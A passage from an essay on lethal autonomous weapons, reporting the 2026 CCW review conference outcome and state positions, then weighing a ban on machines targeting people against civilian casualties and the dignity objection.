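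The seventh review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose 128 member states decide by consensus, did not go that far. It ended early on Saturday 21 November. States agreed to spend two years developing an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. Government experts will draft it and recommend its legal nature, so it is not yet decided whether it will be legally binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said that the path to a legally binding instrument was "still open".

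Nearly 100 countries had pushed for a binding treaty, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026), while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate" in the mandate. Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, had proposed opening negotiations, according to the Associated Press report in WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*. The United States, Russia, Israel and India had been chiefly responsible for blocking such negotiations at the previous review in 2021, according to Human Rights Watch, which suggested then that willing states could write a treaty elsewhere, as they did for landmines and cluster munitions. Such a treaty could come sooner, but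 it would not bind the military powers that stayed out.

A ban on machines targeting people would answer the dignity objection for most of the fighters in the district, because soldiers would have to choose those targets. But a machine that attacks tanks would still kill their crews, and the rule would have to say whether a pick-up truck with a gunner standing in the back counts as an object. Someone who wants a human to decide on every death would object to attacks on both the tank and the truck. Sparrow's complaint about treating people like vermin seems weaker in these cases, because the machine is targeting vehicles.

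The proposal would cause few civilian deaths at sea or in the air. In the district, where the fighters are on foot, the army would have to send its crews, and ten more civilians would die. If the Red Cross is right about the present risk of unlawful attacks, a ban may cause no extra deaths for now. If machines later proved safer than crews against people as well, states would have to decide whether to keep the ban for the sake of dignity alone.
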